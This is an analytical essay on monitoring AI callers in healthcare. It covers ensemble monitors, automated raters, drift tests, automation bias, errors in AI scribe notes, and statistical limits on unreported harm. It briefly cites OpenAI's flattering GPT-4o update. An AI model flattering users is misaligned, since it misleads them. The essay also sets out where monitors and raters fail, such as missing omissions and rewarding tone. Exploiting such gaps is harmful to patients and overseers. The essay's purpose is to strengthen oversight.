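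In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Stanford University researchers used 2,919 CT scans to test this kind of comparison on commercial software that looks for brain bleeds. Hospitals can't see how such products work internally, so the researchers trained five other models, each with a different design, to do the same task. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model measures confidence in the product's result by the share of the five that agree with it. The radiologist can proceed if all five agree, but should look more closely or ask a colleague if few do.

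*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) found that low-confidence warnings consistently improved accuracy when the product had reported a bleed, and that the benefit clearly outweighed the false alarms. When the product had reported no bleed, the warnings helped a little if bleeds were common. If bleeds were rare, a negative result was nearly always right, and the false alarms often outweighed the gains.

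The Ensemble Monitoring Model also struggles with some of the cases where help would be most valuable. Its errors were typically on scans that radiologists find hard too, such as those with extremely faint bleeds, and models with different designs can still all get the same hard case wrong. The monitoring model's performance varied with patients' gender, age and race.

A similar check on phone calls would need narrow questions. Five models could each decide from a recording whether the patient had mentioned swelling, but it is much less clear what agreement about a whole conversation would mean. Developers would also need expert-labelled examples for each new task, which Fang and colleagues name as an obstacle even in radiology. No check during the call can reveal a symptom that the patient never mentions.

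### Escalation logs

Bhimani (2025), Hippocratic AI's chief medical officer, reported in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* that more than 95% of patient calls could run on "auto-pilot". A person joins the remaining calls or reviews them soon afterwards, and the software can log when and why. This log is inexpensive and available immediately. If the nurses who take over also note whether the patient needed them, the hospital learns how many escalations were unnecessary.

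But the log doesn't show which patients needed a nurse and didn't get one. Hippocratic AI reports on its home page that over 31,000 patients were "escalated appropriately to nursing care", a figure that includes only successes. To estimate the missed escalations, someone has to review calls that the AI worker finished by itself.

Mukherjee and colleagues report a 0.07% error rate for Polaris 4.0's escalation decisions. This rate is low, but escalations are also rare. If the rate refers to all answered calls, 100,000 calls would include 770 escalations and 70 wrong decisions about escalation. If most of these errors were missed escalations, the system would overlook roughly one patient for every eleven or twelve it escalated. Mukherjee and colleagues class all these errors as harmless. A grader who has only the transcript can judge whether harm was likely, but can't know what happened to the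 patient.

### Automated raters

Since nobody can listen to millions of calls, vendors grade them with automated raters, which are AI models that score the conversations or decisions of another AI system. A rater receives a transcript and a list of written criteria, and returns a score for each criterion. Hippocratic AI trains its raters on clinicians' judgements and uses them on every call.

The company's raters score the quality and coherence of the conversation, tone, empathy, technique in motivating patients, depth of clarification and adherence to policy. Most of these criteria concern how the AI worker talks rather than whether its advice is right. In the invented call after the knee replacement, the AI worker could record the swollen calf as "normal soreness" and still score well on most of them by being warm, clear and polite.

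Raters also have biases. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google staff, warns that raters tend to rate long answers and their own model's output more highly. It recommends using a rater from a different model family and regularly checking its ratings against cases that experts have graded.

Experts aren't a perfect standard, however. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that two physicians rating the same material commonly diverge by 30% to 40% or more. In the Amazon study, the AI panel and the clinicians agreed 79% to 93% of the time, at least as often as the clinicians agreed with one another. But this "adjacent" agreement also counts scores one point apart on the five-point scale, so a rater could score every conversation one point too high and still do well.

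Even an accurate rater produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 fails, which happens to match Hippocratic AI's claimed error rate. The rater catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the sound calls. For 100,000 calls, the numbers would be:

| | Failed calls | Sound calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
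| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 flags, or about 7%, mark real failures. A nurse reviewing the flagged calls would find 12 or 13 sound ones for every failure, and might start to expect the next one to be fine.

The rater is still very useful, because a nurse who picked calls at random would have to review about 1,000 to find one failure. If the rater wrongly flagged 0.1% of sound calls instead of 1%, about 44% of the calls it flagged would be real failures.

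Checking whether the rater catches 80% of failures is harder. The 20 it missed are among almost 99,000 unflagged calls, so nurses would have to review about 50,000 of those to find ten. A vendor can instead test the rater on calls with known failures. But clinicians recognised those failures, and the rater may do worse on failures that clinicians overlook.

Spot checks, in which people review a random share of contacts, can reveal some failures that the rater misses. Choosing the contacts at random is essential. At the Montreal Heart Institute, doctors could rate the output of AI that analyses images of the heart's arteries. Over 13 weeks they gave 638 ratings, which covered only 14.9% of the reports, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues, who reported these figures, warn against treating the 78.1% as an unbiased measure of accuracy, because doctors looked more often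 at cases that the system had flagged or that seemed inconsistent.

A pilot can be small enough for people to check everything. In the summer of 2025, clinicians at Included Health, a US virtual-care company, reviewed every clinical conversation of a new AI assistant, every day for seven weeks. They judged 96% of its responses accurate and found no safety risk that it had left unaddressed, according to the company's own study. But at WellSpan's volume, listening to every call would take 7,000 hours a month. Even a complete review catches only the errors that people can spot, and spotting an AI system's errors is a separate problem.

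### Statistical tests for drift

The cases an AI worker meets, or how well it handles them, can change over time. This is called drift, and it means that a worker that performed well in spring may perform badly in autumn. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises current monitoring as manual and sporadic, and proposes formal statistical tests instead. The paper covers models that predict such things as a diagnosis or a patient's risk, and deliberately leaves out language models, but much of its reasoning applies to AI workers too.

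The hospital first needs a reference set, such as the calls from a month in which clinicians checked the AI worker thoroughly. It then compares recent calls with that set and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one it found. Suppose 800 of 10,000 patients mentioned swelling in the reference month, and 920 of 10,000 do so this month. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size only about once in 400 comparisons, so the hospital should look for a cause. At a smaller service with 500 calls a month, the same shift would be from 40 patients to 46. Chance alone would produce that gap about half the time, so the service could not tell from it whether anything had changed.

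This comparison doesn't require experts to judge individual calls, but it shows only that something is different, and the difference may be harmless. Dolin and colleagues therefore add a test of performance. Let M₀ be the system's accuracy on the reference set, M₁ its recent accuracy, and τ the largest fall that the hospital considers acceptable. The hospital tests whether M₀ − M₁ exceeds τ by more than chance would explain. Experts have to label recent cases as right or wrong to measure M₁, and their time is scarce.

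Dolin and colleagues propose using experts late and selectively. The hospital runs the cheap comparison on all cases and tests performance only if that comparison shows a significant change. If performance has fallen, the hospital identifies the group of patients affected, such as those over 80, and collects further labels there. A serious fault that affects one patient in twenty could otherwise be missed, because it barely changes the overall average.

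This sequence can miss concept drift, one of the kinds of drift that Dolin and colleagues distinguish. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance because a hospital starts to call older patients. In label shift, the outcomes become more or less common, as flu does in winter. In concept drift, the same input now calls for a different answer. Suppose a hospital begins to send knee patients home a day earlier. They may describe their pain and swelling in the same words as before, but those words may now signal trouble more often. A comparison of transcripts would find no change, so the hospital would never ask its experts to look. It can detect concept drift only if experts label some recent cases even when nothing seems to have changed.

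The model can change as well as the patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 chose different answers to 25.5% of questions from a radiology exam when it was retested several months later. A vendor can detect such changes by giving the model the same test questions after every update.

Hospitals can also compare the system's outputs over time, without labels. Any such test would have flagged the fall in Hippocratic AI's escalation rate in the summer of 2025, but this kind of alarm doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or a new fault.

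A hospital that tracks only how well a model ranks patients by risk can miss errors in the probabilities the model gives. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients correctly from low to high risk, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates.

When failures are rare, even a well-designed performance test takes a lot of work. If an AI worker's failure rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, clinicians would have to grade about 10,000 randomly chosen calls to have a good chance of noticing. They would expect to find 20 failures in that sample instead of 10. At the length of WellSpan's calls, one such test would take more than 400 hours of listening.

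Running many tests at once also produces more false alarms. Hippocratic AI's home page lists 142 "production monitors" for Polaris 6.0 but doesn't describe them. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, staff would get one or two false alarms a day on average. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit the share of false alarms, but stricter limits make it harder to detect a small, real change.

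Few vendors seem to plan for this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. This is only indirect evidence about AI workers, because about 76% of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised are for radiology, according to Fang and colleagues, and these mostly advise a doctor. Plans are also an imperfect measure of monitoring, since a hospital may monitor a product whose vendor has no plan, and some plans may never be carried out.

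### Linking calls to later outcomes

All the methods so far evaluate what the AI worker said or did. To find out whether patients came to harm, a hospital has to match the calls with later records, such as emergency visits, readmissions and deaths. Higham and colleagues did this for Dora by checking for unexpected changes of treatment after its calls to cataract patients. Matching calls with later records can reveal failures that no one would recognise from the transcript, including concept drift.

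The hospital needs permission to combine the records, enough time for harm to appear, and a fair comparison. Patients who answer an automated call and stay on the line may be healthier or more careful than those who hang up, so they could do better even if the call was useless. The records are also often split up, so that the vendor has the conversation, one hospital has the operation notes and another may have the emergency visit. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues consider including health outcomes in monitoring a long-term aim, and name separate stores of data as an obstacle.

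A single hospital may have too few patients to detect a serious effect. Suppose its AI worker phones 1,000 patients a year after knee replacements, and 20 of them would return with a blood clot even if every call were perfect. If missed warning signs raise the number to 25, the hospital can't conclude much, because chance alone would produce 25 or more in about one year out of six. If 50 such hospitals combined their records, they would find 1,250 clots instead of 1,000, far more than chance could plausibly explain. A vendor that serves all 50 could organise this, but only if the hospitals shared their patients' outcomes with it.

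Companies more often report how patients respond to the calls. In a kidney-care programme with 5,590 older adults, Mukherjee and colleagues found that a single welcome call by the AI worker raised the share of completed calls from 46.2% to 62.4% and more than doubled the maximum call length. They also claim faster follow-up of abnormal readings and better adherence to treatment. Longer calls may well contribute to both, but their figures for the programme measure only the calls.

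### Reviewing single incidents

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review individual complications and deaths to learn from them rather than to assign blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* proposes the same kind of conference for failures of clinical AI, including near misses.

A review would begin when someone reports an incident or finds one in an audit. Staff would first save the AI system's input and output, the version that was running, and a record of what people did next. This is urgent because a vendor may update the model, after which nobody can reproduce the answer. A group of clinicians, safety staff and computing specialists would then reconstruct the case and classify it by the trigger that exposed the weakness, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care, and the corrective action. Each action would have a named person in charge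 and a deadline.

One of the paper's illustrative cases concerns methotrexate, a drug that many patients take once a week and that can be very dangerous if taken daily. The patient's medication history was incomplete, and both the patient and the pill bottle indicated daily use. The AI system accepted this instead of recognising a well-known hazard, and it made an unsafe recommendation that could have caused severe harm if a clinician had accepted it. The corrective actions were more specific than any that a chart of average accuracy would have led to, and included an automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate and a pharmacist's review of risky refills.

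There is still little evidence for the method. Two clinicians classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. People who helped design the categories are likely to apply them in the same way. Clinicians who know the categories only from a manual and work from incomplete records of real incidents may agree much less.

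The proposal is also designed for tools that clinicians use, and its reporting form has a field for the role of the staff member who used the AI system. When an AI worker phones a patient, no staff member is using it. But the evidence can be better than after a nurse's call, because the vendor can keep the recording, the model version and every step the software took.

But somebody has to suspect the call first, and doctors who treat the knee patient's blood clot at another hospital have no reason to. By the time anyone suspects it, the vendor may have replaced the model or deleted the recording.

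## Whether human reviewers can catch the errors

Almost every way of monitoring an AI worker relies on people at some point, to grade test calls or read flagged transcripts, for example. Hospitals call this keeping a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers three different arrangements.

Under prior approval, a person reads every output and accepts, edits or rejects it before it takes effect, as the tutors did in the LearnLM trial, so the system only advises. This suits written messages and prescriptions, but a nurse can't approve each sentence of a phone call while the patient waits. Under later review, the AI worker acts alone and a person checks some or all of the contacts afterwards. This review mostly protects later patients, unless it happens soon enough for someone to ring the first patient back. Under escalation, a person sees only the contacts that the system hands over. A service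 can move from one arrangement to another, as Utah does in its trials of AI prescribing.

### How many reviewers each arrangement needs

Suppose a service handles 10,000 contacts a day and each review takes five minutes. Prior approval of every contact would take 833 hours a day, or the full working day of about 104 people. The table compares this with the other arrangements, using the 0.77% escalation rate that Hippocratic AI reported for August 2025.

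| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Reviewers | Reviewers at 100,000 contacts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of everything | 10,000 | 104 | 1,042 |
| Later review of a random 2% | 200 | 2 | 21 |
| Later review of 400 random contacts | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| Escalation of 0.77% | 77 | 1 | 8 |

Only the fixed-size sample needs no extra staff as the service grows. The number of staff needed for escalation also depends on how often the system refers patients to a nurse. At the company's earlier rate of 3.4%, the service would need three or four people instead of one. A vendor that lowers the rate therefore saves the hospital money, even if some of the patients who no longer reach a nurse needed one.

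According to figures cited in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care physicians spend about an hour and a half a day on roughly 150 messages, or 36 seconds each, which is far less than five minutes. At that pace, 12 or 13 people could approve all 10,000 contacts. Prior approval can therefore look affordable if there is no standard for how carefully reviewers should read.

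When clinics adopt AI drafts to save time, their staff have a reason to read the drafts quickly. But the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that the drafts did not consistently save time. In some cases they could add editing work.

### Automation bias

Reviewers with enough time may still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. People can overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes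 when doing so took extra effort. Corrections often take extra effort under prior approval too, since a doctor can send a draft with one click but has to rewrite it to fix a mistake.

*Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) describes simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI-written drafts, some of which contained an error. Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health that studies how people work with medical technology, said that 75% of the physicians missed the error. He blamed the task rather than the doctors, because people are generally poor at staying vigilant. The article doesn't give the number of physicians or the kinds of error, so it is hard to know how widely the 75% applies.

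Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial with physicians trained in AI. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

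*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the average covers all six cases and the flawed advice didn't affect scores on the three cases where the advice was sound, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much the flawed advice lowered scores. Some of the gap may exist because good advice raised the other group's scores.

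In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first without help and then after seeing an answer and its sources from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

However, CORA's sources made its mistakes harder to resist. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right gave up their own answer 8% of the time if they saw no support for CORA's answer in its sources, and 65% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it. These percentages come from only 48 decisions. The sources may not be the whole cause, because a physician who already found the answer convincing might have judged them less strictly.

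*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes another experiment, in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. Good advice corrected a wrong judgement only 29 times. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the experts failed to catch an AI error. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

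The most encouraging result comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented statements) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They mostly recognised these, and cardiologists who used AMIE made fewer errors overall. They could also check its responses against source material. In one case, a cardiologist could see from an MRI scan report that it didn't mention a heart feature AMIE had described on the scan.

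Reviewers of a good AI worker may well do worse than the participants in these experiments, because they would rarely encounter errors. In the Pakistani trial, half of the cases given to the physicians who got flawed advice contained an error. If an AI worker fails once in 1,000 contacts, someone who reviews 96 contacts a day would encounter a failure about once every two working weeks.

A run of correct outputs can also make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%.

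Feedback on whether patients recovered doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had labelled as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. The labels had no bearing on recovery, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, but they still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. Because they had treated fewer of the "slightly sensitive" patients, they had also seen fewer of them recover, which seemed to confirm the label.

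Better design can reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of the AI's recommendations. Half also saw the AI's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal probably helps least with mistakes that all the models share, where a human reviewer matters most.

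Reviewers can also make good output worse. A trade article in Medical Economics describes research in which adding a human double-check lowered performance when the AI alone was better than people. One reason it gives is that people, especially highly trained experts, often override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. A hospital that adds reviewers therefore needs to count the good outputs they make worse as well as the errors they catch.

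### Errors in AI-written notes

The quickest way to review a call is to read the AI worker's own summary, as Benton County planned to do. But a summary may leave out what went wrong. In the invented knee case, even an attentive nurse would find nothing wrong with the note "normal soreness" unless she also had the recording or transcript.

The best evidence on such notes concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Ratwani and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial products. They turned recordings of 11 real appointments into scripts, which researchers and junior doctors read aloud to the scribes. The junior doctors then found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes, an average of nearly three per note. Of these errors, 69% were omissions.

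Ratwani has said that his organisation sees multiple errors in each patient encounter, but in the published study the junior doctors noticed no errors in 13 of the 44 notes. The study was small and took place outside a real clinic. Biro suggests, though the study did not test this, that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to spot, because they have to remember what is missing, whereas an invented symptom is there on the page.

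Newer scribes still make many errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report a census in which three products in current use processed the same 142 consultations. Of the resulting 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations.

Automated raters are a poor substitute for human reviewers in finding omissions. Fox and colleagues gave the raters pairs of notes, one with a fact removed, and the raters did little better than chance at scoring the incomplete note lower. They were much better at detecting added or altered facts. Results improved when the rater first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive version of this method still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Fox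 works for Composo, a company that sells software for evaluating AI, so an independent replication would be useful. Human reviewers could check notes against the same list of facts, so that they at least wouldn't have to notice omissions unprompted.

Many of these errors may do no harm. *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent*, an article on the medical-coding site HCC Buddy, summarises a 2024 pilot at UC Davis Health. Physicians reviewed 356 notes and judged 94.7% free of significant errors, although 18% omitted something. People also leave things out, but notes by 11 AI scribes scored lower than notes by 18 human note takers on five standard cases, according to HealthDay (2026).

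### Whether samples must grow with volume

A service can review a smaller share of its contacts as it handles more of them, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many contacts are sampled and hardly at all on how many the service handles. Pollsters use samples of similar size for small and large countries for the same reason.

If 5% of contacts fail and the reviewers recognise every failure, they can expect to find 20 in a random sample of 400. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or about 2 percentage points, so their estimate will usually lie between 3% and 7%. This holds whether the service handles 10,000 contacts a day or a million, so four reviewers are enough to learn that an AI worker often fails to ask about fever.

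The reply does not hold when failures are rare. If one contact in 10,000 goes wrong, a daily sample of 400 will include a failure about once every 25 days. If reviewers miss three out of four errors, as the physicians in Ratwani's simulations did, they will recognise one about every 100 days. That wait is the same at any volume, but a service with a million contacts a day produces 100 of these failures daily, compared with one a day at a service with 10,000 contacts.

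A larger sample doesn't correct for failures that reviewers overlook. If they recognise only half of all failures, a true rate of 5% will look like 2.5% whether they review 400 contacts or 40,000. A service can estimate what share they miss by mixing contacts with known failures into their work. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The added failures also give reviewers more to find, which may help them stay alert.

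As a service grows, it often becomes more varied, and a sample of reviews that is large enough for the whole service can be too small for a single hospital or group of callers. If 400 reviews cover 50 hospitals equally, each hospital gets eight. If 1% of callers speak Spanish, the 400 reviews will include about four of their calls. The service can sample more calls from small groups, but it then needs more reviewers whenever it adds a language, a task or a type of patient.

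## How many people a failure reaches before it is stopped

Reviewers who read a random sample of contacts mostly find common failures. A failure that injures one patient in 100,000 will usually be discovered only after it has injured several people and somebody has reported it. Until then, the vendor can truthfully say it knows of no harm. That statement is more reassuring if the AI worker has handled many contacts and someone was likely to notice an injury.

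### The rule of three

An AI worker that harms nobody in 300 contacts may still have a true rate of harm above zero. If it harms one person in 1,000 on average, it has about a 74% chance of handling 300 contacts without harming anyone. If it harms one in 100, the chance is still about 5%. Under the statistical rule of three, an event that does not happen in n contacts has a true rate of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

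To derive the rule, suppose that every contact has the same chance p of causing harm and that the contacts are independent. The chance of n harmless contacts in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

The second line uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 contacts, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. The difference is negligible for thousands of contacts.

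The rule of three gives a ceiling on the rate of harm, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, warns that the rule can make side effects that never appeared in trials look more common than they are. It also notes that the rule applies to subgroups. If an AI worker handled 10,000 calls without causing harm, and 100 of them were in Arabic, the ceiling is about 0.03% for all calls but 3% for calls in Arabic.

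Even a perfect score on a small test set is weak evidence about rare failures. Hippocratic AI reports using about 160 samples per task on average to compare language models, with larger sets for safety. A model that got all 160 right could still fail on nearly 2% of similar cases.

### Hippocratic AI's record of no harm

On its home page, Hippocratic AI claims "Zero incidents of harm since inception" next to its count of more than 323 million patient interactions. The company has not described any follow-up to find out what happened after those interactions. If it did follow up every one and found no harm, the rule of three would put the rate of harm below about 1 in 100 million. Its test calls are better evidence in one respect, because a clinician took part in each one and could flag dangerous advice.

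Mukherjee and colleagues report 306,965 test calls across all the versions they tested, but don't say how many tested the final version. That version scored 99.58%, with a confidence interval of 0.05 percentage points on either side, which implies about 64,000 calls. Because the published figures are rounded, the true number could be between about 53,000 and 79,000.

The clinicians found no advice in these calls that risked severe harm or death. By the rule of three, the true rate of such advice could still be as high as 3 in 64,000, or about 1 in 21,000 calls. At that rate, about 470 of the 10 million real patient calls that the company cites would contain such advice. The real number may be far lower.

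The ceiling also holds only if the clinicians found no calls that risked severe harm. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the result as "complete elimination" of that risk, but they report it as 0.00%, which could be rounded from as many as three calls in 64,000. Three such calls would raise the ceiling to about 1 in 8,000.

The company's newest version, Polaris 6.0, may have had slightly less testing. *Built For Trust*, which covers Polaris 5.0, reports more than 725,000 test calls, and the company's home page now lists more than 775,000. If clinicians made all the additional calls to the new version, it has had about 50,000 test calls, which puts the ceiling at about 1 in 17,000. The company can't use all 775,000 calls to support a lower ceiling because most of them tested older versions, some of which gave dangerous advice.

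Those older versions also give reason to doubt that no harm occurred just because none was recorded. In tests of Polaris 2.0, 0.10% of the advice risked severe harm, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. The company had already reported more than 1.85 million patient calls when it released Polaris 3.0 in March 2025. If dangerous advice had been as common in those calls as in the tests, there would have been about 1,850 cases. The real number was probably lower, because the total may include unanswered calls, many real calls are simple, and clinicians who test a system look for errors. Most patients who get dangerous advice also escape injury, because they ignore it or ask someone else. But if even one case in a hundred had led to harm, about 18 patients would have been harmed without the company recording it.

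The company's scores for Polaris 1.0 also conflict on severe errors. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* gives a severe-harm rate of 0.06%, while Mukherjee and colleagues give 0.32%, plus another 0.06% for advice that risked death.

Researchers who review drug trials have long faced claims like this. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary is at least rare there. The same result is much weaker evidence if only 10% answer. Similarly, an absence of reported harm means more at a hospital that phones every patient a month after an automated call than at one that waits for complaints.

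When a complication does not occur in a study, some medical researchers also report an upper limit on its true rate. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a study of a device for very ill patients, does this for each complication that did not occur, and adds that observing no cases does not establish a true rate of zero. A vendor of AI callers could easily do the same for its test calls, but for real calls it would also need to know how many injuries it never hears about.

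### How much harm goes unreported

The reporting rate is the share of harms that someone recognises, links to the AI system and reports. The best evidence of how low this rate can be comes from drug safety, because doctors in many countries have reported suspected side effects to national agencies for decades. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects researchers had detected with those doctors had reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* and several other articles cite their finding that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported.

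According to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the middle half of the estimates of the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, which means that 2% to 18% of reactions were reported. Reporting was better in studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, but a median of 85% of cases still went unreported, so agencies heard of only about one in seven.

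Even conspicuous injuries often go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a reaction, usually to a drug, in which large areas of skin die and peel off. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study that counted 674 episodes in Canada over six years, of which only 4% were reported to the national programme. At a single Australian hospital, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs. Staff can therefore report most serious cases under the right conditions, but a national average may be far lower than the rate at a hospital where staff report diligently.

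The reporting rate could be higher for AI workers than for drugs, because the vendor may still have a recording of an automated call. It could also be lower, because doctors who see peeling skin know to ask about new medicines, but a blood clot after an operation gives them no reason to ask about an automated call.

A vendor could measure what share of harms is reported to it. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of eye-drop side effects that people reported unprompted, per 10,000 daily doses sold, with the number found when researchers actively followed patients. The whole team behind the paper works in the drug-safety department of a pharmaceutical company, so a firm could feasibly use this method. A vendor of AI callers could ring back a random sample of patients, count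 the harms per 10,000 contacts, and compare the result with the complaints it had received. This would work best for fairly common harms. If a harm affects one patient in 100,000, the vendor would have to ring back 300,000 patients to expect three cases.

If the reporting rate r is known, even roughly, it can be used to estimate how many harms could have occurred without any being reported. If n contacts each have a probability p of causing harm, the vendor can expect n·p·r reports. By the same reasoning as before, zero reports are compatible with up to about three expected reports, and therefore with up to about 3/r harms. A vendor with no reports could have harmed up to about 60 people if 5% of harms are reported, or about 300 if 1% are.

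These limits don't depend on the number of contacts. If Hippocratic AI knew that it would hear about at least 5% of serious harms, its record of zero would be reassuring, because the limit of 60 harms in 10 million calls is only one in about 170,000. Without a known minimum reporting rate, a record of zero puts no upper limit on the number of harms.

### Harm before correction

A simple formula shows how the speed of deployment affects the number of people a fault harms. It is arithmetic rather than a published model, and all the inputs below are invented. Suppose an AI worker has a fault from the first day. It handles v contacts a day, each with a chance p of harming someone. Staff need k reports before they suspect the AI worker, and then take L days (the correction delay) to stop the fault everywhere.

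The fault harms v·p people a day, so reports arrive at a rate of v·p·r a day. Staff will have k reports after k ÷ (v·p·r) days on average, by which time the fault has harmed k/r people. It then goes on harming v·p people a day for L more days:

expected harms before correction ≈ k/r + v·p·L

The table uses k = 3 reports, a reporting rate of 5%, one harm in 100,000 contacts and a correction delay of 60 days.

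| Contacts a day | Days until the third report | Harms by then | Harms during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 60 | 0.6 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 60 | 600 | 660 |

A service with 1,000 contacts a day would need more than 16 years to collect three reports, and would almost certainly replace the model before then without learning of the fault. A service with a million contacts a day would have the reports within a week. People who favour fast deployment are therefore right that large numbers of contacts expose rare faults sooner. But the number of harms before the third report is the same at any daily volume, and the number that occur while people investigate and repair the fault grows in proportion to that volume.

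The best way to reduce harm also changes with volume. At 1,000 contacts a day, doubling the reporting rate would prevent about 30 harms, while halving the correction delay would prevent less than one. At a million contacts a day, doubling the reporting rate would still prevent about 30, but halving the delay would prevent 300. The two changes would prevent the same number of harms at 100,000 contacts a day.

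Correcting a fault in a medical AI worker could take sixty days. About two days after finishing the release of its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI began to correct it, and a delay that short would reduce the number of people harmed by the fault in the table from 660 to about 80. But OpenAI could see what was wrong just by reading the replies. If three patients at different hospitals had strokes after automated calls, somebody would have to get their records, find the recordings, decide whether the calls had contributed, and work out which part of the system to change. Hospitals might also hesitate to switch off an AI worker that was handling thousands of calls a day if they no longer had the staff to take over.

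A growing service does more harm during the delay than its current volume suggests. If the number of contacts doubles every D days, the harms during the delay are

v·p × (D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(L/D) − 1)

Suppose the service has reached a million contacts a day when the third report arrives, and its volume doubles every 30 days. By the end of the 60-day delay it handles four million a day, and the 600 harms in the table become about 1,300. With a 90-day delay, this growth would raise the number of harms from 900 to about 3,000. A company that stopped adding customers as soon as it suspected a fault could avoid the extra harm, even if it took as long to find the cause.

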